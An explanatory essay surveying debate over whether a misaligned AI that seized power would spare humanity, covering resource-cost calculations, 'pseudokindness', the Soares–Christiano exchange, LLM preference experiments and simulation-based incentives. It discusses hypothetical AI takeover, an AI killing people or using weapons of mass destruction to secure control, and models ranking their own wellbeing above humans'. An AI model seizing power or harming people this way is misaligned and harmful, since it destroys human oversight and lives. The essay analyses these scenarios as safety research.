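# Two reasons a misaligned AI might spare humans: direct care left by training, and acausal or simulation-based incentives

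## Why a very small reason might be enough to spare humanity

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Many researchers who study advanced AI think a capable enough one could take effectively all power from humans. Even those who expect a takeover disagree about whether people would survive it. Some think the AI might well leave humans alive, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so, so even a very weak reason would be enough.

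People have offered two such reasons. The AI might care about humans very slightly because its developers trained it on human data. Or it might expect other agents, such as aliens, the operators of a simulation or humans in another branch of reality, to reward its restraint or show similar restraint. People often mention the two reasons together, but the first is a guess about the AI's mind, while the second is mostly a guess about which other agents exist and what they want. Both depend on the claim that sparing humans would take very little of the AI's resources. That claim developed in reply to an older argument that an AI with no feelings about humans would kill everyone.

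### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover, set out the older argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He recalled, while warning that he had not redone the calculation in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to think or build faster and launch its space probes sooner, which would let it reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range. The sun holds far more energy. An AI that surrounded it with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output, would freeze the Earth even if it never attacked anyone.

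Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere even if the sun or asteroids could meet its needs, because it doesn't have to choose between them. The only condition is that the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

Sparing humans also carries a risk for the AI, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build a rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to run a monitoring system that billions of them are trying to evade. A commenter under the post disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living human would use little energy compared with that person's own body.

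Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that trade would not save humans either. Economists since Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. But that result assumes both parties go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that a party's work is worth more than the land or sunlight it uses, which is why horses could be sent to the glue factory once cars replaced them. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output, so leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere for it would be like the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to spend it on something he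 doesn't want.

Soares's argument assumes that the AI is indifferent to humans. When commenters objected that an AI might care a little, he added a line to the top of the post saying that it concerned only an AI "truly indifferent to humanity", and he agreed that the argument alone could not show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also requires showing that the AI won't care. Soares believes it won't. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the entire problem of giving it the right goals.

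Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that a sufficiently powerful AI with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them. Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at only about one in four, accepts this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025. Soares and Yudkowsky accept it too, and they call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their estimates differ from Greenblatt's largely because they disagree with him about whether the AI would have a reason to spare humans and how strong that reason would have to be.

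### The price of sparing

In a comment under Soares's post, Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI from human feedback, asked for a number on how many more resources an AI gets by killing humans. He guessed somewhere between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. That fraction is the share of its long-run resources that an AI gives up by keeping humans alive.

An AI that spared humanity would lose far more from delay than from leaving people land and sunlight. If it can eventually reach billions of galaxies, each with something like a hundred billion stars, then the whole output of one star is around one part in a thousand billion billion of the total. But an AI that expanded its industry on Earth as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat; Greenblatt mentions boiling oceans and a dismantled biosphere. To avoid killing people, it would have to pause while it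 moved them into shelters, or do more of its early building elsewhere. Either would slow its expansion, and galaxies would drift out of reach in the meantime.

How fast they drift is a matter of physics. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that because the expansion of space is accelerating, there is a limit to how far anything that leaves Earth today can ever get, even at the speed of light. The limit is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost in a year is

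3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion,

or about three galaxies. Ord, a philosopher, had already given the rounded figure of one part in five billion in *The precipice* (2020), where he was asking whether humanity should rush into space. He thought not, since the relative loss is so slow. David Matolcsi carried the figure over to a misaligned AI in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). It does depend on the standard cosmological model; if the expansion of space does not go on accelerating, someone will have to redo the calculation.

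Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would slow the AI's expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose about one part in 66 billion. A full year's delay would still lose less than a billionth, which supports Greenblatt's summary of "well less than one billionth".

Aliens could increase the loss from waiting, because they might claim territory in the meantime. Matolcsi argues that expanding civilisations must be at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common, one would have taken the Earth already. He puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year, but he seems to have calculated this from distance rather than volume. If such aliens surrounded us at exactly that range, the loss by volume would be nearer three parts in a hundred million per year, or about one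 part in 400 million per month. This is above Greenblatt's figure but still very small. Matolcsi also suggests that some of the delay may not add to the loss, because a careful AI would want to think for a while before launching probes it might lose control of, and it could build its industrial base on Mars.

### What counts as sparing

The share of its resources the AI would give up also depends on what it preserves. Leaving the Earth's environment intact would take the most, though Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth, and at Ord's rate a billionth equals the loss from about five and a half years of delay. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boil would take less. Scanning everyone's brain and keeping only the uploads, meaning digital emulations of those brains, would take less still. Greenblatt puts that nearer one trillionth, and possibly less, where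 a trillionth equals the loss from two days of delay.

Sparing humans, in the plain sense, means leaving existing people alive after the takeover. Writers disagree about whether uploading people counts as sparing them. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. He does count a forced upload that the person would reject, as well as altering someone so heavily that they become a very different person. He defines extinction as every human in this universe being dead, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

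Soares has a stricter definition of survival. He finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but if the AI has burned everyone's bodies, he calls that death even if the aliens provide an afterlife. He also doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces humanity with some optimised facsimile. Two people could therefore agree on everything that would happen after a takeover and still give quite different odds of survival, because they define survival differently.

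### Why a low price matters, and when it rises

To show how small a trillionth is, Christiano notes that humanity's total income is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100. Human societies spend far more than that on things that bring them little material return, such as protecting the environment, respecting gods that most of the spenders doubt exist, and treating fictional characters well. If an AI had even a faint preference for human survival, of the kind people have about thousands of things, that preference could easily outweigh what the AI would gain from the extra resources.

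A slight wish to be rid of humans, or to do something with the Earth that humans would not survive, would be just as decisive as a slight wish to keep them, as Christiano also says. Greenblatt considers an active wish to kill most people unlikely, but he does not dismiss it, because humans figure heavily in an AI's training and it could end up with odd preferences about them.

"Tiny" covers a wide range here. A month of delay loses about fifteen trillionths of the resources the AI could otherwise reach, so an AI willing to give up exactly one trillionth could provide the uploads but not the shelters. That share is small, but it amounts to a quarter of a galaxy on average, or some 25 billion stars. An AI that sets aside a fixed fraction of its wealth for minor causes would barely be affected, but one that considers what else it could do with 25 billion stars might decide not to spare humans.

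Several things could make the AI's sacrifice many orders of magnitude larger. The effect of impatience is the easiest to calculate. If the AI values everything one per cent less for each year it is delayed, a month's delay reduces the value by about one part in 1,200, tens of millions of times more than the lost galaxies do. Far milder impatience would matter too. Greenblatt's example is an AI that loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and a discount of around a thousandth of one per cent a year is enough to bring the loss to about one part in a million. He adds that very impatient AIs are somewhat less worrying in another respect, because a takeover with slow benefits is worth less to them and they have more reason to accept a deal with humans instead.

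Christiano worried most about competition between AIs. If all the AIs delay expanding by a few days, they lose almost nothing as a group. But if one AI pauses while its rivals continue, the rivals may take a large part of what it would have had. Each AI could therefore be willing to share in a delay that keeps humans alive, but unable to delay alone without losing too much. They might agree to slow down together. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

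The estimate so far assumes an AI that has already won. Before then, restraint could lower its chance of winning. If killing a large number of people raised the AI's odds of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up about one per cent of everything it hopes to get, which is ten million times more than giving up a billionth. A faint motive would not outweigh a loss that large. Matolcsi, who is hopeful about survival in general, concedes that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction if they brought it closer to control. John-Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, doubts that the takeover and what follows can be separated so neatly. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, giving an AI that had been content to ignore them a reason to exterminate them. On the other hand, Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might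 sometimes help an AI, for instance by letting it keep human allies while it still needs them.

A last difficulty is that an agent may never get round to acting on a weak preference, even one that takes few resources to satisfy. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities unconnected with their other work, though he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might manage better. Levin goes further and questions whether a rogue AI would weigh its choices by how many galaxies it stood to lose. He says that when today's systems defy people, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious persona, and he expects some of that to carry over to later systems. I find this hard to weigh against Greenblatt's point that developers select AIs strongly for competence, which should weed out the more obvious kinds of irrationality.

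### Two kinds of reason

People want some things for their own sake and others only as a means. Soares illustrates the difference with horses. People once kept most horses to pull things, and the number of horses collapsed when cars did that better. The horses that remain are there largely because some people like having them around. A new invention wouldn't make that reason obsolete, although a change in people's tastes could.

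Direct care is a preference about humans that the AI holds for its own sake, regardless of what other agents do. It might be left over from training on human writing and human approval, and it need not be warm or strong. Soares and Christiano have argued most over a version that Soares calls pseudokindness, a willingness to spend some share of resources on satisfying the preferences of weak agents that already exist. Direct care can support survival even in a universe with no agents besides the AI and humans. Its main weakness is that an AI might care about something close to humans but not about the actual people.

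An external incentive is a reason to spare humans that depends on what other agents do or would do. The AI may not care about humans at all and spare them only to trade them or to meet a condition of someone's offer. Aliens it meets later might offer something in exchange for living humans. It might also fear that its whole world is a simulation whose operators reward mercy, and Matolcsi wants future humans to run such simulations. An external incentive fails unless someone other than the AI cares about humans, has something to offer, and wants humans spared more than the other things they could get in exchange.

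External incentives can be causal or acausal. A causal incentive comes from the effects of an action. For example, if the AI keeps humans alive and aliens arrive a million years later and give it a few stars in exchange for them, sparing the humans caused the AI to receive the stars, as in ordinary trade.

An acausal reason has no such chain of effects. Nothing an AI does on Earth today can ever reach an agent well beyond the 16.5 billion light years that Ord gives as the limit of our influence, or humans in a branch of reality that has already split from ours. Yet the distant agent might be able to predict what an AI in this position would do, and act on the prediction. Or it might reason so much like the AI that the AI's choice is good evidence of what the agent chooses. An AI that spares humans for either reason is relying on a link between two decisions, with no signal passing between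 them. Some decision theories treat such a link as a reason to act and others do not, so an acausal incentive requires both an AI with the right sort of decision theory and a distant agent with the right sort of preferences.

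## A faint direct concern for humans picked up in training

Much of the public argument about whether a misaligned AI would have any direct care for humans took place in 2023, in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argued that intelligence alone would not make an AI want a universe full of varied, flourishing minds. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the idea, which he thought Soares and Yudkowsky kept implying, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

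### Pseudokindness and its levels

Christiano used "kindness" in a narrow sense, to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would set aside for this. Soares thought the word had too many other associations, so in his reply he renamed the trait "pseudokindness".

The definition excludes much that people might call kind. The agents have to exist already, so an AI that wiped out humanity and created a trillion happier beings would not be pseudokind. They are also weak, meaning they can do little to reward or punish the AI. And the AI has to satisfy their preferences rather than its own taste in creatures. In Christiano's example, someone who only liked the look of cows might be better satisfied by a highly optimised cow-shaped object, whereas a pseudokind person cares whether the actual cows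 get what they want.

Soares named the levels with metric prefixes. A micro-pseudokind agent would spend a millionth of its resources this way, and a pico-pseudokind agent a trillionth. Ord's figures imply that about 16 billion galaxies are within reach. A trillionth of that is more than a billion and a half stars, and a billionth is about 16 galaxies. Christiano said that at a trillionth it matters whether a stored or simulated copy of a person counts as a survivor, but at a billionth he didn't think the humans would have to die.

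Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way", there was a decent chance that today's humans would have an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would spend that much on people's preferences, and doubted even more that it would do so in the right way.

### Christiano's argument from the human example

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they care a little about weaker creatures. They kill cows to get something they want, but Christiano thinks they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity as a whole would give far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth. That would make it at least a million times less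 kind than humans, and he wanted to know why they were so confident.

One example is weak evidence, and people can fool themselves by picking a trait they already have and calling it normal. Christiano replies that this would be a fair objection if the question were whether an AI will like art, since people ask that only because they like art themselves. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, so he argues that humans didn't pick this question to suit themselves.

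He then argues that preferences form in a messy way. A person has a great many separate drives, and the less they have to do with one another, the more chances there are for one of them to be kind. Suppose a mind has a trillion drives, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind. If they arise independently, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − 1/10¹²)^(10¹²) ≈ 63%.

If a single cause shaped all of an AI's drives, the chance that any of them includes concern for humans could be as low as one in a trillion, though this figure is only an illustration. Several independent drives would raise the chance by an unknown amount, because nobody knows how many an AI would have.

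An AI's faint concern for humans could still disappear after training. Christiano thinks selection would barely weaken it, because an agent that gives up a trillionth of its resources performs almost exactly as well as one that gives up nothing. A commenter in a later discussion was less sure, and expected AIs to build successors over many generations, with competition eroding small amounts of concern. Another replied that an AI with a little concern could still do whatever it needed to for power first and attend to humans afterwards. That seems right if the AIs can coordinate well enough for humans to survive the early period.

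As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to several accidents. People needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, lived among allies, and used empathy to model one another. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of becoming kind, and machine-learning systems essentially none. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion because, if ten unrelated accidents each added a bit of kindness, other minds will have accidents of their own, and a total of many small contributions tends to vary less than one that depends on a single accident.

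Christiano did find one objection compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly dumb and has had little time to work on them since, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He thought this would eliminate kindness only if kindness was a real handicap in training, and he agreed that enough training under that condition would eliminate it. This is probably the weakest point in his case, because developers increasingly reward models for getting results in long tasks. Nobody has shown that kindness to humans reduces a model's reward much in those tasks, but a developer who wanted ruthless negotiators or cyberweapons could easily create tasks where it does.

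### How training could leave such a preference

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further by rewarding the answers and actions that people or automated graders prefer. Christiano points out that the model is imitating people, who are somewhat kind, and that users strongly expect it to seem kind. Being kind to humans is also a very good way to earn reward.

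Soares holds that getting an AI to care even slightly is nearly as hard as aligning it fully. Christiano replies that humans became kind without any effort to make them so. Yudkowsky expects training to produce something other than kindness. Evolution selected people for eating energy-rich food and having children, but once they had the technology, they invented ice cream and condoms. An AI trained towards kindness might likewise want some odd substitute that satisfies it better than real people do. Christiano found this hard to square with Yudkowsky's acceptance that pressures much weaker than training left humans with lasting kindness.

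Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed Soares and Yudkowsky's book shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, adds a reason to expect human-like motives. Evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. A language model learns what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean very early, so later training can build motives from those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to become part of what the system wants.

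In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that training data would give an AI a lasting concern for humans. They grant that the data includes the idea of free people getting what they want, and that humans seem to pick up small preferences about almost anything they come across. But they suspect that this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal life. An AI that absorbed preferences just by reading about them would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. Even if a young AI did acquire the right preference, they mostly don't expect it to survive once the AI begins to reflect on and modify itself.

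The text models learn from also covers every degree of human decency. One commenter complained that an AI that inherits "a sliver of kindness" could resemble anyone from Buddha to Stalin, since Stalin presumably cared about somebody. Later training for helpfulness and harmlessness probably shifts a model towards the better end of that range, at least in how it behaves.

A weaker variant of the preference is to respect the boundaries of whoever already exists, without actively helping them. An AI might do this much as a decent person doesn't knock down a stranger's house to get a slightly better view. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2023 discussion, suggested strict non-intervention as a first approximation of pseudokindness: the AI gives humans and their surroundings some resources and lets them carry on. The AI then doesn't need to work out what people really want, but it still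 has to give up some sunlight for the Earth. It also has to give weight to people merely because they were there first, and an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged has no reason to do that.

### Whether the AI would care in the right way

If an AI did set aside a trillionth of its resources for satisfying human preferences, Soares imagines it granting wishes that only the most careful people manage to use without destroying themselves. He also asks whether such an AI would let a baby grow up, since the baby has no preference about that. To satisfy preferences well, he says, an AI would need something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares thinks a superintelligence could work this out, but he worries that it might care about some other interpretation of "preferences" instead.

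The book's supplement gives a longer list of ways an AI's concern for humans could go wrong. An AI might fulfil people's spiteful wishes along with their loving ones, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. It might decide that all animals count nearly as much as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might put digitised humans into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the environment became its permanent dictator. Soares and Yudkowsky use these examples to show how much room there is for error, and say they expect reality to be stranger.

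An AI could have all human values at a very low weight, in which case it might set aside a small but decent part of the universe for them. Or it could have only some human-like drives. If it shared every human value except the liking for novelty, for example, it might repeat the same "best" day forever. Training seems much more likely to produce a partial set of human values than a complete set at low weight.

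Christiano thinks this makes a simple thing sound exotic. When ordinary people try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate the help, they try something else. He allows that an unreflective utilitarian, someone who tries to maximise total wellbeing, might continue with "help" that its recipients consider as bad as murder. But most people would ask the recipients, learn that they don't want to die, and not kill them. This requires respecting their autonomy and what they say, but not a theory of extrapolated volition.

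Soares replied that people don't have very consistent preferences. They might endorse each step of a long path and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as a teenager might if given the power to commit permanently to a half-baked philosophy. This is a serious worry about what would happen to the survivors, but weaker evidence that no one would survive. Another commenter noted that nearly any measure of what humans want should include their wish not to die out.

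Soares's other objection applies even if the AI understands human preferences correctly. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship. The fish as they are would then get nothing, and the low price wouldn't protect them, because the alternative costs the same. So he doubts that even humans are micro-pseudokind in the defined sense, which would remove Christiano's one example. The supplement makes a similar point about conservation: people who love nature would still, if they could, edit out the larvae that eat their hosts alive. An AI fond of humans might likewise want to change them.

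Christiano's rule of asking the beneficiaries only partly answers this. It describes how a person with ordinary respect for others behaves, and Soares argues that an AI might have the fondness without the respect. But the $5 example seems to work partly because fish can't object, whereas humans could clearly tell the AI that they did not want it to improve them.

Soares said the exchange had nudged him towards thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them rather than kill them, and that the argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. He was also unsure whether he would put the chance of people simply ending up dead above 90%. By then, much of the disagreement was about what a faintly caring AI would do to the people it kept. Greenblatt would count the more extreme kinds of warping as death.

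Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, objected for a different reason. He expects the concept of kindness to stop making sense when a much smarter mind examines it. People once cared a great deal about pleasing sky gods, and their descendants stopped when they decided that "god" was not a useful concept. A smarter mind might likewise abandon "existing", "weak" and "preference", and Habryka suspects that on reflection even he would give no special weight to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022. Christiano replied that this amounts to predicting that people would give up almost all of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for long enough, which he doesn't believe. Another commenter conceded that kindness might turn out to be several different concepts but doubted that this would matter. People could argue for years over whether to care about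 a fish's pleasure, its habitat or its freedom from interference, the commenter argued, and still find an action that is better than killing the fish by all three standards.

### Preferences that humans would not welcome

An AI that has picked up one small human-like preference may well have picked up others. A commenter asked Christiano why a trillionth of concern for weak agents should not come with a trillionth of pleasure in an enemy's suffering, or in exercising arbitrary power over people. The commenter added that, from a purely selfish point of view, being killed might be preferable to the combined result of those preferences. Christiano agreed that an AI could care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and was denying only that it would be indifferent. But he thought spite much less likely in AI systems than in people, because training doesn't reward it. The commenter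 could imagine exceptions, such as training AIs against one another, or trying to teach an AI a sense of justice and leaving it wanting to punish.

An AI's preferences could harm people without being cruel. In the discussion under Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, a commenter listed things an AI might want to do with the Earth that would kill everyone on it: make the economy grow, save the ecosystem, maximise law-abiding behaviour, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that an AI could usually satisfy such a preference and still keep people alive somewhere else, because doing so would take very few resources.

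That reply works for wishes about the planet but not for wishes about the people. An AI that wanted humans to approve of everything it did, or to become more perfect versions of themselves, could not satisfy that wish while leaving them alone. Greenblatt estimates about an 8% chance that such preferences lead to many deaths and about a 4% chance that they lead to extinction. His estimates are low because he expects an AI that reflected on its values to end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. But the same reasoning weakens the case for direct care, which is also a preference about those people.

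An AI could also want something human-like and accept a substitute, as a child who wants a pet may settle for a plush toy. Such an AI doesn't fit Christiano's definition because it isn't satisfying the preferences of actual people, but training could produce this trait instead of the one he defined.

### Slight caring and a slight share of resources

Christiano and Greenblatt describe faint care as a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources. A commenter under Greenblatt's post called this a fallacy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 fills the pantry with peaches rather than giving apples 1% of the space. Even someone who wanted some variety might buy their five favourite fruits and no apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy of something else to either.

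The disagreement is easiest to see with linear values, meaning that an AI regards twice as many galaxies as twice as good. Let *N* be the number of galaxies it can reach and *p* the fraction it loses by sparing humans. For a month's delay *p* is about one part in 66 billion. An AI that reserves a fixed share *s* of its wealth for humans will spare them if

*s* > *p*.

The size of the universe doesn't matter to this AI. Now take one that places a fixed absolute value on human survival, equal to *h* galaxies' worth of whatever it likes best. It will spare them if

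*h* > *p* × *N*.

With 16.5 billion galaxies in reach, *p* × *N* is a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. Even an AI that valued humanity as much as a thousand solar systems would care too little to accept the month's delay, by a factor of 25 million. If it learned that it could reach more galaxies than it had thought, the delay would lose it more of them, while its concern for humans stayed the same.

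| Galaxies within reach | Lost to a month's delay | AI that reserves a billionth for humans | AI that values humans at one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 billion | 0.025 | Has 1.65 galaxies to spend, spares them | Spares them |
| 16.5 billion | 0.25 | Has 16.5 galaxies to spend, spares them | Spares them |
| 165 billion | 2.5 | Has 165 galaxies to spend, spares them | Does not |

Another commenter took the absolute view further, roughly estimating that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could instead do as much computing as all the world's present computers would in about three billion years. An AI that wanted computation above all would not consider that a trivial sacrifice, however small a fraction of the universe the matter was.

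The answer would change if the AI had diminishing returns from galaxies. Suppose their value to the AI grows with the logarithm of their number, so that each doubling adds the same amount, and human survival adds a small fixed bonus *w*. Then the AI spares humans if *w* is greater than −ln(1 − *p*), which is almost exactly *p* when *p* is this small. The threshold again doesn't depend on the number of galaxies, and a bonus of one part in 66 billion is enough.

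Greenblatt uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything, and says he is not relying on diminishing returns. He calls the peaches-and-apples attitude a slight preference instead. He finds slight caring natural because people often care about what they do as well as how the universe ends up. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A critic in the same thread called a fixed share a case of human scope insensitivity, the habit of caring about the same amount whether the stakes are large or enormous, and argued that a mind with this habit would be worse at many other things. Greenblatt doesn't think it's obvious that every advanced mind would value only the final arrangement of matter, and value it roughly linearly.

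An AI that cares about humans might still not help them if it likes a vast number of other causes as much, because helping all of them would use up a large part of its resources. Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that an AI cares enough for its own reasons to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources, which would cover a delay of over six months. Elsewhere in the thread he gave roughly 50% for an AI being slightly kind in the sense needed. The commenter who had raised the problem of too many causes said 25% at most, with a personal estimate much lower. I don't see how anyone could narrow this range much by argument, because it depends on how the motives of an AI that nobody has built will be organised.

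The commenter who wrote about peaches also argued that a model's answer to a quick question may not predict what it would do over a long plan. If a single choice settled the matter, a model with a weak liking for a preserved Earth might sometimes choose it. But replacing a galaxy takes many steps, and at each one the model could go back to what it likes more. Most measurements of current models' preferences consist of quick questions.

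### What trained models seem to prefer about humans

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped and fitted a score to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's value varies from one answer to the next around an average μ with a spread σ, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

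Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If one set of scores predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent. They became more so as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples went in a circle, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*.

The models valued human lives, but not in ways their developers would have chosen. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. More encouragingly, larger models generally gave low rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. Different models' preferences also grew more alike with scale,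 which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. That would support the idea that models pick up preferences from human writing.

These exchange rates are based on the assumption that the value of *N* lives rises with the logarithm of *N*, and the curve often fitted very well. Logarithmic returns would let even a faint concern for humans have a large effect. But the curve describes answers about how many people or animals live, which doesn't show that a future AI would value additional galaxies in the same way.

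Researchers disagree about whether more capable models come closer to human values. The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. According to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models judge these cases more as people do, but the gap shrinks slowly. It follows a power law with an exponent of 0.10, so a model ten times larger closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire about broader moral concerns and found the reverse. Models differed from a representative sample of people, and the more capable ones differed more. Both results may be right, because a model could agree with most people about whom a car should hit but differ from them on broader moral concerns.

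A larger difficulty is that stated preferences may not motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences across four sets of outcomes. Three sets involved numbers of lives saved, among people of different religions, people of different countries or animals of different species, and the fourth involved policy proposals. Scores fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome had been promised.

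The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. The models were able to write better, winning 76.8% of the time when urged to make an effort and 61.2% when told they were "world-class" rather than "skilled". They won only 40.5% of the time when winning would have funded something plainly harmful. So the content of the outcome could affect the work, but the models' own rankings of the outcomes did not.

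*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) found a similar split. Models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but there was no sign that preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks. A commenter on *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, objected that it is hard to make a model believe that human lives depend on an essay. One of the researchers agreed that it was tricky to make the task realistic without hinting at the behaviour they were looking for, but thought they had struck a good balance. The objection still has some force, because a person who cares about human lives might also fail to write a better essay in response to an implausible promise about a sponsor.

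None of this tests for a preference as weak as the one Christiano has in mind. An experiment with a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points could easily miss a motive that directs only a trillionth of an agent's spending, so Zhou and Ackerman's result does not rule out pico-pseudokindness. The coherent rankings do not show that it exists, and they are also poor evidence of how much a model values each outcome, which we would need to know to estimate what share of its resources an AI would give up. A model can rank every outcome consistently without its answers fixing how much more it values one than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) addresses this gap by testing whether a single set of dollar values can explain a model's answers to different kinds of question.

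A superintelligence would also have options that no current model has had. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a model which acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, because it has never been able to remake the world and replace people with something it likes better. Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about alignment often learn from bad behaviour and ignore good behaviour. Those who took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard should also take later chatbots' good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence to the contrary. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if some pictures that would never fool a person can fool it.

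But Carlsmith's optimism is mostly about AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and an AI that has taken over did not refuse. He accepts that the future will be roughly worthless to humans if an AI optimises it extremely hard for long-term goals that are not quite right and that give no real weight to anything exactly right. Training that failed to stop an AI from seizing power might still have left it unwilling to kill, since people can lose one scruple and keep another. None of these experiments measured how often an AI willing to seize power would be unwilling to kill.

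## Sparing humans in case the world is a simulation

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if it thought there was some chance that its world was a computer simulation, run by a civilisation that wants to see how it treats people. If the AI had just taken over the world, killing everyone could lose it a reward from that civilisation worth far more than the Earth. An AI that spares humans for this reason is making a simulation bet.

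### From a threat to an offer

Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early message board about advanced AI. Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI first, it would copy the rogue AI they might have built instead and test the copy in a simulated world. If the copy destroyed the simulated humanity, the friendly AI would switch it off. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it wasn't the copy.

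Turchin (2021) describes in *Message to Any Future AI* how Nelson even left the terms of the promise open. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best if he had made it in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one. Turchin points out that the rogue AI has to believe a lot for this to work: that people could have built a friendly AI, that the friendly AI could model the rogue, and that Nelson would be able to instruct the friendly AI.

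The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about which of many possible observers one is. An AI is captured if it thinks it is probably in a simulation and therefore does what it expects the simulators to want, whether or not any simulators exist.

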